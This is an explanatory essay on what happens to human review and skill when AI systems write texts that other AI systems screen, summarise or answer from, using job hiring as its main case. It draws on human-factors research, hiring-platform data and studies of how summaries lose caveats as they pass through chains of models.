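# What happens to human skill and human review when AI systems write for and read from other AI systems

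## How people leave the exchange when AI both writes and reads

An AI-to-AI pipeline is a chain in which one AI system writes or alters a text and another reads, scores or acts on it. For example, a chatbot drafts a job application and a screening program ranks it, or one coding assistant writes a change to a program and another reviews it. People usually start these chains and are responsible for the result, but they may see little of the steps in between. This raises the questions of whether the people who remain can still catch mistakes and whether, over time, they will still know how. Much of the vocabulary for discussing both questions comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, whose researchers met the same difficulty decades ago in chemical plants and cockpits. Training new models on AI-written text is a separate subject because it concerns how developers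 make models, not how people use them.

### One job application, twice

In an invented case, a haulage firm advertises for a depot planner. One applicant has never held the title of planner, but for two years she drew up the night rota at a smaller firm because the man responsible for it was often ill. She spends an evening writing a CV and covering letter that explain this. Eighty people apply. A recruiter reads the applications over two days, some more carefully than others, makes notes, ranks a dozen names and starts telephoning. He is curious about the rota, so he rings her.

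When both sides use AI, the applicant pastes her old CV and the advertisement into a chatbot, which produces a new CV and a letter using the advertisement's phrases. The rota becomes "supported shift operations". She skims the draft and sends it. At the firm, one AI system condenses each application to five lines, and an AI evaluator (a system that scores, ranks, approves or rejects content) ranks the summaries. Six hundred people have applied this time. The recruiter sees names and scores and opens the top fifteen, and the firm's software sends everyone else a polite refusal. The applicant ranked 140th, so she receives a refusal even though no one at the firm has decided against her in any ordinary sense.

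The chain has four stages: write, summarise, evaluate and act. The recruiter used to do everything after the writing himself, so if he had a doubt while ranking applicants, he could go back to the letter. Once separate systems do the work, the letter can be checked again only if someone opens the file.

Human-factors researchers have long divided work along similar lines. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that most tasks break down into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and that designers can automate each step to a different degree. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe this proposal in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a draft chapter on military automation. Summarising, evaluating and acting fit the scheme well enough, but writing fits badly. Unlike a radar, an applicant has a strong stake in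 what the reader concludes, and she can now use AI to help her write.

The all-human version is an imperfect benchmark. A recruiter reading his seventieth letter on a Friday afternoon also misses things, and the firm may well fill the post better with the ranking than without it.

### Where a person can stand

A person *in the loop* must approve each item before anything happens. A person *on the loop* watches and may step in. A person *out of the loop* does neither. The Patriot air-defence missile system, described by Cummings and colleagues, has a mode for each of the first two positions. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless the operator vetoes it within about fifteen seconds. Crews typically left the system in automatic. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Cummings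 and colleagues tentatively link these incidents to problems in the automatic mode, suggesting that fifteen seconds was too short to deal with false radar targets and also establish whether an aircraft was friendly.

The recruiter could hold any of these positions. He might have to confirm each refusal, or the refusals might go out at six o'clock unless he stops one, or the software might send them without him. He can also hold different positions at different stages, in the loop when the firm acts and out of it when the summariser shortens a letter to five lines. An applicant therefore learns little from "there is a human in the loop" without knowing which stage the human is at.

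She also cannot tell from it whether the human looks at anything. *Meaningful human review* is review by a person who has the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. For example, the recruiter opens the full applications around the cut-off and sometimes moves a name up. *Nominal review* is approval by a person who does not examine the item, as when the recruiter clicks "confirm" under a list of 585 refusals.

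Several habits of mind can make review less meaningful and more nominal. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. For example, the recruiter might read a strong letter but go with the system's low score, or not look at a forged certificate because the system raised no warning. *Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. After six months of decent shortlists, the recruiter might stop opening applications below the fifteenth name. Experiments have measured both habits, but the two overlap, and some researchers would merge them.

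*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. (Economists also use the word in a different sense, for jobs that come to require less skill.) For example, a recruiter who was good at spotting an odd but promising career finds that he can no longer do it after some years of working from AI-ranked lists. His younger colleague, who joined after the lists were introduced, never had the ability. This is an example of *skills never formed*, which are abilities that newcomers don't acquire because AI does the work that used to teach them.

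### What automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why these problems occur together. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants, where a computer keeps the process steady. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The remaining tasks may be an arbitrary collection, but they mostly consist of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

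Operators need skill to take over a process, and that skill fades without use. When an experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting, he makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. An inexperienced operator makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been monitoring may have become inexperienced. Knowledge of the process also fades, because how easily people recall it depends on how often they use it, and they build it only by acting and seeing what happens. Operators ought to be more skilled than average when they take over, because something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the monitors of her day were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

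People are no better at monitoring. Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. A traditional remedy is to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

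The difficulty is as much one of logic as of attention. The plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well, a task Bainbridge called impossible. The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time, so he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate in the first place, it is unclear what his opinion is worth.

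Not all of this carries over to recruiters. They don't have to correct a shortlist within seconds, and Bainbridge ended by remarking that people who are free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But recruiters are worse off than plant operators in one respect, because their judgement depends on feedback they don't get. A plant that drifts out of control will usually show it sooner or later, but when a good applicant ranked 140th goes to work somewhere else, the recruiter doesn't find out.

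### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

People who have handed a task to an automatic system cope worse when it fails than people who were doing the task themselves. Human-factors researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris examined it in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies coded rules to reach a recommendation. After the program failed, people made decisions more slowly, and this was associated with low *situation awareness* (how well a person perceives what is going on, understands it and can project what comes next). Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from processing information actively to processing it passively.

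Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, listed four consequences of being out of the loop. Operators miss changes they should act on, trust the computer too much, lose track of the situation and lose the skill of manual control. One role that produces these effects, the "passive information processor", closely fits the recruiter. This person observes what another controller has done and accepts or rejects it. Kaber and Endsley consider him out of the loop, but the usual policy definition puts him in it because he approves every item. Their term describes how well he understands and controls the work, while the policy term describes his formal role, which he can keep long after he has lost that understanding and control.

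It also matters which part of a task the computer takes. Kaber and Endsley had thirty students clear moving targets from a screen under ten ways of dividing the work between person and computer, with the automation cutting out for a minute at a time. Students cleared the most targets when they formed the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out, and fewer when the computer helped to form the strategy. But they missed the most targets when they had no automation at all. Ten-minute trials of a simple simulation cannot show skill fading over years, and clearing targets is very different from judging people. Still, hiring software tends towards a different arrangement, which the experimenters called "Rigid System", in which the computer alone generates the options and the person picks from them.

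Endsley later became chief scientist of the U.S. Air Force, whose *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) reports that decision aids often lengthen the time people take to decide without the hoped-for gain in accuracy. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), she described an "automation conundrum": as a system grows more reliable, its operators' situation awareness falls, and they become less able to take over when needed. Similarly, the better the ranking program, the less reason the recruiter has to keep reading applications.

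### What a second AI system adds

Bainbridge's operator supervised one machine, which controlled a physical process that went on whether or not anyone described it. When AI both writes and reads, people review machine output instead, and three further difficulties arise.

When AI both writes and reads, no person may ever see the original text. Bainbridge passed on a suggestion that plants should wire their main readings directly to the display, so that operators would not depend entirely on computer-generated pictures in an emergency. The nearest equivalent in hiring is the application itself, which the recruiter can in principle open, but it contains a letter written by a chatbot. The applicant's own account of the rota may exist only in what she typed to the chatbot, if she typed it at all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) raises a related concern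 about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little direction. Developers often build these from several model-driven roles, such as planner, executor and evaluator, and the interaction between the roles can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research and has no experiment of its own, but the five-line summary can obscure information in a similar way.

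Summaries may also reduce how much people learn, a problem Bainbridge partly foresaw. Research on memory suggested to her that people remember material better the more they have to process it for meaning. She wondered how much operators would learn about a plant from a display so successful that they could take it in without thinking. A recruiter who reads only digests may likewise learn little about applicants.

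Chatbots also let people send far more letters, because each one no longer takes an evening to write. The firm's *review capacity*, the amount of content its people can examine properly in a given time, does not change. Suppose the recruiter has thirty hours a week for reading and needs six minutes for each application, so he can review three hundred. If six hundred arrive, he has three minutes for each. If three thousand arrive, he has thirty-six seconds, and his approval is nominal however careful he means to be. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar problem among people who supervise agents. The intermediate steps come faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and users who must keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat those tired approvals as evidence of success and train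 on them, and the system may then drift towards confident, skimmable output that users scrutinize even less.

An AI checker is the obvious remedy for volume, but it may have *correlated errors* with the AI writer, meaning that the two tend to make mistakes on the same items, so one fails to catch the other's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drafting system puts a serious error into ten of every hundred letters. A checker that misses one error in ten, whatever the error, lets one bad letter through. If the checker learned from much the same text as the writer, and therefore misses six in ten of this writer's errors, six get through. The recruiter sees the same tick beside each of them. He can't learn of the problem from the checker's advertised accuracy if its makers measured it on other systems' mistakes. A related hazard is *self-preference*, an AI evaluator's tendency to score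 text from its own model above equally good text from elsewhere.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents will be harder than learning how far to trust search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that keeping up with a plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a document. That seems right for someone supervising an agent, but the argument is less decisive for the recruiter, whose ranked list looks much like a page of search results. To adapt, he has to find out when the list was wrong, and most of the evidence for that is in the applications he did not open.

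## Why cheap AI writing leads to AI reading

In the haulage example, chatbots increased the number of applications from eighty to six hundred, and the firm used software to read them. Many employers seem to have had a similar experience. When AI makes applications easier to write, people send more of them. Recruiters then have less time for each one, so they use software for the first reading. Applicants who keep hearing nothing send even more.

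Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring-software company Greenhouse, calls this an "AI doom loop". He told Royle (2026), in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad*, that an applicant can pay about $20 for a tool that applies to every job on Greenhouse's platform. An employer may receive hundreds or thousands of applications within a day or two as a result. Chait sells products that he says offer ways out of the loop, and most of the data on it comes from his company and its competitors.

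### Minutes per application

The arithmetic behind the loop is simple:

reading time per item = hours available / number of items

Greenhouse's customers received an average of 116 applications per opening in 2022 and 244 in 2025, according to Black Enterprise's *Your AI-Generated Resume Could Be Hurting Your Job Search* (2026). If a firm set aside ten recruiter hours for each opening, it would have had about 5.2 minutes for each application in 2022 and 2.5 minutes in 2025.

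Those averages come from more than 640 million applications to over 6,000 companies. Metaview's *474 applications per role* cites a lower Greenhouse series, based on about 17 million applications to some 800 organisations. Recruiting Headlines' *The Hire Standard* (2026) describes a dataset of that size as European, so the two series probably differ because they cover different places. Metaview, which sells screening software, has also analysed third-party records of 128 million applications to 1,612 companies, and reports both the median and the mean.

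| Applications per opening | 2022 | 2025 | Minutes for each, given ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse, larger dataset (mean) | 116 | 244 | 5.2, falling to 2.5 |
| Greenhouse, apparently Europe (mean) | 98 | 183 | 6.1, falling to 3.3 |
| Metaview (mean) | 59.5 | 181.2 | 10.1, falling to 3.3 |
| Metaview (median) | 5 | 26 | 120, falling to 23 |

Half of the 2025 openings in Metaview's data drew 26 applications or fewer. A recruiter with ten hours for one of those openings could spend at least 23 minutes on each application. A minority of very popular openings raise the mean, and Metaview found that the type of job did little to predict which ones. Recruiters therefore have far too little time to read applications for some openings, but enough for many others. Still, a firm that has bought screening software for its busiest openings has little reason to switch it off for the rest.

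It's also unclear how much of the increase AI caused. Metaview concedes that its records don't show how people wrote their applications, and that the mix of companies changed from year to year. Hindustan Times' *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters* cites another Greenhouse figure that is more direct evidence. The average candidate now sends 239% more applications than when ChatGPT was released in 2022. But people also apply for more jobs when jobs are hard to get.

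Recruiters' hours have changed along with the number of applications. The European employers in Greenhouse's data cut their recruiting teams by 57% between 2022 and 2025, while monthly hires per recruiter rose by 113%, so the smaller teams filled nearly as many posts. If the time for each opening fell in line with staffing, the ten hours fell to 4.3, or 1.4 minutes for each of 183 applications. Employers seem to have created a good part of the shortage of time themselves.

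The loop may not continue forever. In the US edition of Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026), applications stayed flat between January and August 2026 while hires rose by 27.7%. Metaview's mean number of applications per opening is almost the same for 2026 as for 2025, although the median has risen from 26 to 45 and the 2026 figures cover only part of the year. Perhaps most people who want to apply in bulk already do, and openings that used to get fewer applications are catching up.

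### The price of a reader

A firm with too many applications could hire more recruiters, or pick fifty applications at random and read those properly. Software is popular largely because it costs so little. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) compares the costs directly. The researchers recruited 208 people online to write captions for twenty pictures each, then had both graduate students and GPT-4o, at the time ChatGPT's most advanced model, grade the results. Three students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. The AI grading cost $11.67, not counting the researchers' time on the script, which took a day to code and run.

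Excluding that day, the students cost about 555 times as much as the AI, which costs roughly a quarter of a cent per caption. A second batch would need little new code. Captions are much easier to judge than careers, and a low price doesn't show that the grades are right. But a recruiter spends the same few minutes on the two-hundredth application as on the first, while a firm with screening software pays very little for each additional one.

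Almog and colleagues mainly tested whether people write differently for a machine. They randomly assigned participants to be told that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge their captions, and paid a dollar for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Participants who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) in less time (85 seconds, against 94). At a given length, their captions scored 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation lower, depending on who or what graded them. These participants were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers inferred mainly from pasted text, but tool use did not explain the drop in quality.

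So AI reading may encourage longer and more careless writing, which would help keep the loop going. The evidence is thin, because the participants were strangers captioning pictures for about an hour, and job applicants have far more at stake.

TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* reports that 79% of the more than 1,300 recruiters and hiring managers in a Greenhouse survey used AI in hiring, typically to filter applications. Reports differ on what the filters do. The Irish Times reported from the Greenhouse research that AI filtering now rejects the vast majority of applications, but Black Enterprise cites a study in which 92% of 25 American recruiters said their systems did not automatically reject anyone over a CV's content, formatting or design. Automated screening can instead consist of eligibility questions and scores that help recruiters decide whom to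 read first. If a recruiter stops reading before reaching a low-ranked applicant, the effect is much the same as an automatic rejection.

### Why neither side stops

A simple game shows how an applicant and a firm could reach an outcome that neither wanted. The applicant chooses whether to write with or without AI, and the firm chooses whether to read with or without AI. The invented numbers below rank the outcomes for each side from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the applicant's number first.

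| | Firm reads by hand | Firm reads with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Applicant writes by hand** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Applicant writes with AI** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the firm reads by hand, the applicant gains by using AI because she saves her evenings and still gets a careful reader. If the firm reads with AI, she gains again because she avoids spending an evening on a letter that perhaps no one will open. The firm also gains from AI in both cases. When people write their own letters, software can sort informative letters with little effort. When chatbots write them, a recruiter who insists on reading everything spends days on polished text from which he learns little, and software spares him that work. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better with AI whatever the other does, so both automate and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if neither had.

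The result assumes that the two sides can't make a binding agreement and deal with each other only once, so neither can reward the other for restraint. This is realistic for most applicants and firms. The game also treats all applicants as one person. With hundreds of applicants, each has a stronger incentive to use AI, because someone who writes her own letter saves the recruiter no noticeable time and falls behind the others.

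Another assumption is that firms don't penalise AI writing. Some firms, including Anthropic and Mastercard, try to discourage it by asking candidates not to send cover letters written entirely by AI. If recruiters could reliably spot and reject such letters, applicants would have a reason to write their own. However, 89% of British and Irish employers in the Greenhouse survey believed they had turned away real candidates because the applications seemed fake or AI-generated, according to TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*. Applicants would have even more reason to use AI if a firm's screening model favoured text from the same model.

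The most doubtful assumption is that both sides prefer the all-human outcome to the automated one. It has some support, since two-thirds of the managers in the same survey preferred manual screening to AI, and Axios (2026) reports that only 21% of recruiters felt "very confident" that their systems weren't weeding out qualified people. But people can dislike the present arrangement without wanting the old one back. If the software finds better people than a tired recruiter does, the firm's payoff of 2 should be a 4, and the firm has no dilemma.

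The table also leaves out timing. Robert Newry says jobseekers can try a new tool without worrying about discrimination law or asking an IT department. According to the Hindustan Times article, he tells his clients that they will lose the arms race. His company, Arctic Shores, sells psychometric tests, so he benefits if they buy those instead, but he is probably right that applicants can adopt new tools before employers do.

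### What a letter used to show

A tailored cover letter was useful to employers partly because it took effort to write. The economist Michael Spence set out the general idea in 1973 that an action can reveal a hidden quality if it is easier for people who have that quality than for people who don't.

Suppose a tailored letter improves an applicant's prospects by an amount worth £50 to them. A well-suited applicant knows the work and can write one in an hour, which costs her £20 in time. A poorly suited applicant would need five hours, or £100, so he doesn't bother. The employer can then treat a tailored letter as a sign that the applicant is well suited. If a chatbot cuts the cost to £1 for both applicants, both send one, and the letter no longer helps the employer tell them apart.

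*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off coding jobs and freelancers reply with a short proposal and a price. The site's records show how long each freelancer spent on an application and, from April 2023, whether they used the site's AI writing tool. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job.

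Before AI writing became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. After AI writing became common, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion. Among proposals that freelancers wrote with the site's AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to reflect less effort.

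These comparisons can't show who lost work as a result, since AI also changed what freelancers could do and which jobs employers posted. Galdin and Silbert therefore fitted a model of the market to data from before AI writing and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers had little other evidence of ability, because visible characteristics such as reputation on the site explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability. They relied on price instead, and able freelancers tended to charge more.

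The 19% and 14% are estimates for a hypothetical market that has lost the signal completely. They also fit the game above rather badly. In the simulation, average wages fell by 5% and workers were 4% worse off, but employers were better off by less than 1%, because lower pay more than made up for weaker hires. On these numbers, employers would have no strong reason to want handwritten proposals back, and able freelancers would bear most of the loss. A haulage firm filling a permanent post might want them back, since a bad hire could stay for years.

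A letter's content can also be useful. The applicant who drew up the night rota told the recruiter about her experience and also showed that she cared enough to spend an evening on the letter. AI more or less automatically destroys the evidence of effort, but the fact about the rota remains useful if it survives the drafting and someone can check it by telephone. Employers do seem to be looking for evidence that a chatbot can't supply so easily. Nine in ten of the British and Irish employers in the Greenhouse survey had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications, and nearly half of these had added another human interview, which takes up more of the time that was already short.

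### The hearing that most applicants never had

Many applicants never had the careful human reading that applicants lose in the game. In Greenhouse's American data for 2026, 32 of every 1,000 applications led to a first interview. Ophir Samson, the company's head of voice AI, told TechCentral.ie that for most applicants "a human conversation was never on the table". He thinks the real choice is between a CV lost in a pile and fifteen minutes with an AI interviewer. Greenhouse recently bought a company that makes AI interviewers, so it stands to gain if people agree with him. But he is right about the time, because interviewing 244 applicants for fifteen minutes each would take a recruiter 61 hours.

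The best evidence that AI can conduct such interviews comes from a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2025), *Voice AI in Firms*. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed an initial screening were assigned at random to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. The voice agent followed the same guide as the recruiters and disclosed at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview and a standardised test.

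In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, against 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Recruiters at PSG had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. The AI interviews covered more of the required topics on average, and applicants reported gender discrimination less often (3.30%, against 5.98%). However, 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and another 7% had technical problems. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, and according to the paper, the firm had no part in the analysis.

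This is strong evidence about one kind of job, but it doesn't quite test Samson's claim. Applicants in both groups got an interview, so the experiment compares an AI interviewer with a human one, while Samson compares an AI interview with no interview. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI-led interviews as the human-led ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. A firm that interviews all 244 applicants for fifteen minutes each gathers 61 hours of conversation. If its recruiter still has ten hours for the opening, he has 2.5 minutes for each interview, the same as he had for each CV, so he will want a summary.

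*Better Together* (2025) describes an AI interviewer that writes a report on each candidate's skills for the recruiter. In one of its experiments, an employer invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, but 1,108, about a quarter, completed it.

Applicants disagree about whether an AI interview counts as being heard. When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose, 78% picked the AI, although they tended to have lower test scores than those who picked a human. In Greenhouse's surveys, 57% of British and Irish jobseekers who had taken a live AI interview thought it had helped them to show their skills. But in an earlier survey described by The Irish Times, only 9% of Irish jobseekers who had taken an AI interview progressed to the next round, and 39% never heard back. Participants in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) took an AI interviewer in high-stakes settings as a sign that the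 organisation did not value their time. PSG's applicants knew that a person would review the conversation, which may have made a difference.

### Limits on volume

An institution can limit submissions instead of reading them faster. OpenAI limits each candidate to five job applications in six months, and the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, caps applications per investigator. Conference organisers and software teams have the same problem with papers and code, so limits appeal to them too.

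How much a cap helps depends on who is sending the excess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 people each apply to a company twice and 50 people each apply twenty times. The company receives 2,900 applications. A cap of five per person cuts that to 2,150, giving recruiters about a third more time for each. The cap does nothing if the excess comes from thousands of people who each apply once. It also doesn't stop a person from sending one application to each of a thousand companies, which is what the $20 tools are for. A cap can work better for a large research funder, because it receives many of the same investigator's proposals, but it may also turn away good proposals from productive groups. There is still little direct evidence on whether caps improve what people submit or how carefully anyone reads it.

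Greenhouse limits how many applications a jobseeker can mark as a first choice, rather than how many they can send. Its "My Dream Job" feature allows one mark a month across every company on the platform. Chait told Royle that jobseekers have marked nearly half a million applications this way and that employers hire these applicants at about five times the usual rate. The limit could well restore some of the information that employers used to get from the effort applicants made. But people presumably mark jobs that suit them, and many would have done better than average without the mark, so the fivefold difference doesn't measure the feature's effect.

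Chait also hopes that compulsory AI interviews will discourage people from applying in bulk, since nobody wants to sit through a thousand of them. A half-hour interview demands effort from the applicant, much as writing a letter once did, and *Better Together* notes that completing one may reveal a stronger preference for the job. This works only while applicants have to attend the interviews themselves. Chait expects that both sides will eventually send AI agents to talk to each other, and by then an interview will take the applicant no more effort than a letter does now.

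## How meaning and errors change as text passes through several AI systems

When AI both writes and reads, a text may go through several systems before anyone acts on it. Each system can drop or change something, and the next one works from whatever it receives. Small losses can add up, and an early mistake can look like any other fact by the time it reaches the last reader. An AI checker will catch some of these mistakes, but often fewer than its general accuracy suggests.

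### One doubt, three stages

In another hypothetical case, the haulage firm tests route-planning software at one depot, and the manager jots down the result. One AI system expands his notes into a four-page report, a second summarises it for head office, and a third uses the summary to answer a director who asks whether the software reduces late deliveries.

| Text | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Manager's notes | "Late drops down from 9% to 6% over six weeks. But our two biggest customers were shut for two of them, so might just be that." |
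| AI report | Page one: "During a six-week trial, late deliveries fell from 9% to 6%." Page four: "Temporary customer closures may have influenced results." |
| AI summary | "A trial of the new software cut late deliveries by a third." |
| AI answer | "Yes. The software reduces late deliveries by about a third." |

The report keeps the manager's doubt but puts it three pages away from the result and softens "might just be that" to "may have influenced". The summariser has room for one paragraph, so it uses the opening and leaves out the doubt. It also changes "fell" to "cut", which implies that the software caused the drop. The last system then presents one depot's result as a general fact about the software.

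The final answer matches the summary, so anyone who compared the two would find nothing wrong. The director can't tell that a doubt was left out, because a careful trial at twenty depots might have led to the same sentence. If she asks about caveats, the system can only search the summary, which has none.

### How often summaries lose the limits

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured this kind of loss in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three changes: a finding about particular people becoming a claim about a whole category, the past tense becoming the present, and a description becoming a recommendation. The director's answer contains the first two changes.

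One abstract concluded that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 model described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. This description left out the doses and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

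Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim of this sort. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked only for a summary, the number rose to 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with Llama 3.3. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies increased the number for most of them. ChatGPT-4o went from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 31 to 24.

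People summarized the full articles better than the AI systems did. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in those that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The gap might have been smaller if the comparison had been with summaries by university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate.

These counts probably overstate the harm. A summary that changed "was associated" to "is associated" counted as broader, though that change would harm few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader claims were true. The newest models they tested date from early 2025 and have since had several successors. However, most of the newer models in the test did worse than the older ones, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

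*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, examined the last stage of the chain, where an AI system answers a question about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in June and July 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers overall and 72% of Gemini's. The Sofia Globe reports that 20% of answers had major problems of accuracy, such as invented or outdated details.

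Sourcing errors are especially troublesome in a chain because a reader who suspects that a caveat is missing has to go back to the original, and a wrong or absent attribution makes that harder. These rates can change quickly. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37% in the comparable part of the later study. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

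### Models playing the telephone game

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested longer chains in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* by having small models translate short English texts into another language and back a hundred times. One text was a news story about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. In the version after fifty rounds, the bus was receiving compensation and there had been an explosion.

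A larger model scored each version by splitting it into separate claims and checking them against the original. On news stories, Meta's Llama lost an average of 0.4 percentage points of factual accuracy per round of translation through French and 1.8 through Thai. In the hardest set-up, two models shared the work and each round went through four other languages. After ten rounds, or fifty translations, only about 5% of the claims still matched the original. Accuracy also fell when the models only rephrased English text. But when Mohamed and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls how random the output is, close to zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady.

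Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, wanted to know where texts drift to. They ran six models through chains of 50 steps, asking them to rephrase a text, continue it or take inspiration from it. They then fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its length, from the same property of the first one:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

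If *s* lies between −1 and 1, running the chain repeatedly moves any text's value towards *I* / (1 − *s*). For example, if *I* is 300 characters and *s* is 0.4 (both invented values), a text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700, then 580, and approaches 500. A text of 100 characters grows towards 500 too. Perez and colleagues found such a resting point for every combination of model, task and property they tested. The pull was strongest for toxicity, which usually fell quickly to almost nothing. It was also stronger when the instructions left more freedom. If job applications behave similarly, letters that began very differently will become harder to tell apart.

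Repeated rewriting can also make a description more flattering. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Interactions in the Communication Era*, had a model refine a passage from a classic novel several times. A "tall, gaunt, pallid" man in worn clothes became "statuesque and slender", and the text eventually mentioned only his complexion, not that it was pale. Someone who read only the last version would have no reason to suspect that he had looked ill in the original.

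A newer experiment suggests that this distortion is avoidable, contrary to what Mohamed and colleagues claim. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) put twelve facts into a short brief and had models pass it on six times, in five formats. A strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, kept at least 97% of the facts in every format. It kept all of them when told in plain English to convey every fact and leave names and numbers unchanged. A very small model kept between 61% and 82%. Zeng concluded that a chain collapses only if the models are weak or the stages have to transform the text.

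This is encouraging for chains that only pass messages along. But the brief consisted of facts such as names, deadlines and port numbers, and every model had instructions to keep them all. Summarisers have to leave things out, and a hedge such as "might just be that" is harder to preserve than a port number. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) comes closer to the depot case, because its agents had to work something out from evidence before passing it on. All six models tested lost knowledge in the handover, mostly when summarising an earlier summary rather than the evidence itself. Writing each new summary from the original evidence may therefore help.

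### The arithmetic of a chain

If each stage preserves a claim with probability 0.95, the claim survives five stages with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Nearly a quarter of the claims disappear, even though each stage looks reliable on its own.

This calculation assumes that the stages are independent, so a claim that has survived four of them is as likely as any other to disappear at the fifth. It also assumes that lost claims don't come back. The second assumption is mostly reasonable, because a later system that sees only the shortened text could restore a missing claim only by guessing.

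The assumption of independence is more doubtful, because some claims are more likely to survive than others. Suppose that 90 of every 100 claims always survive, while each of the other ten has a 50% chance of being lost at each stage. The first stage preserves 95% of claims on average, as before, but about 90 claims survive all five stages, instead of the 77 expected under independence. Each of those ten claims has only a 3% chance of surviving all five. If they are mostly qualifications, as the results on scientific summaries suggest, a chain could keep 90% of its claims and lose nearly every caveat.

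The experiments partly support this picture. Most of the losses in Zeng's strong model came at the first step, and Mohamed and colleagues saw similar early losses at low temperature. But the simple calculation is close for weak models. Of the facts that Zeng's small model got right in its first message, 74% to 94% were still right five steps later, depending on the format.

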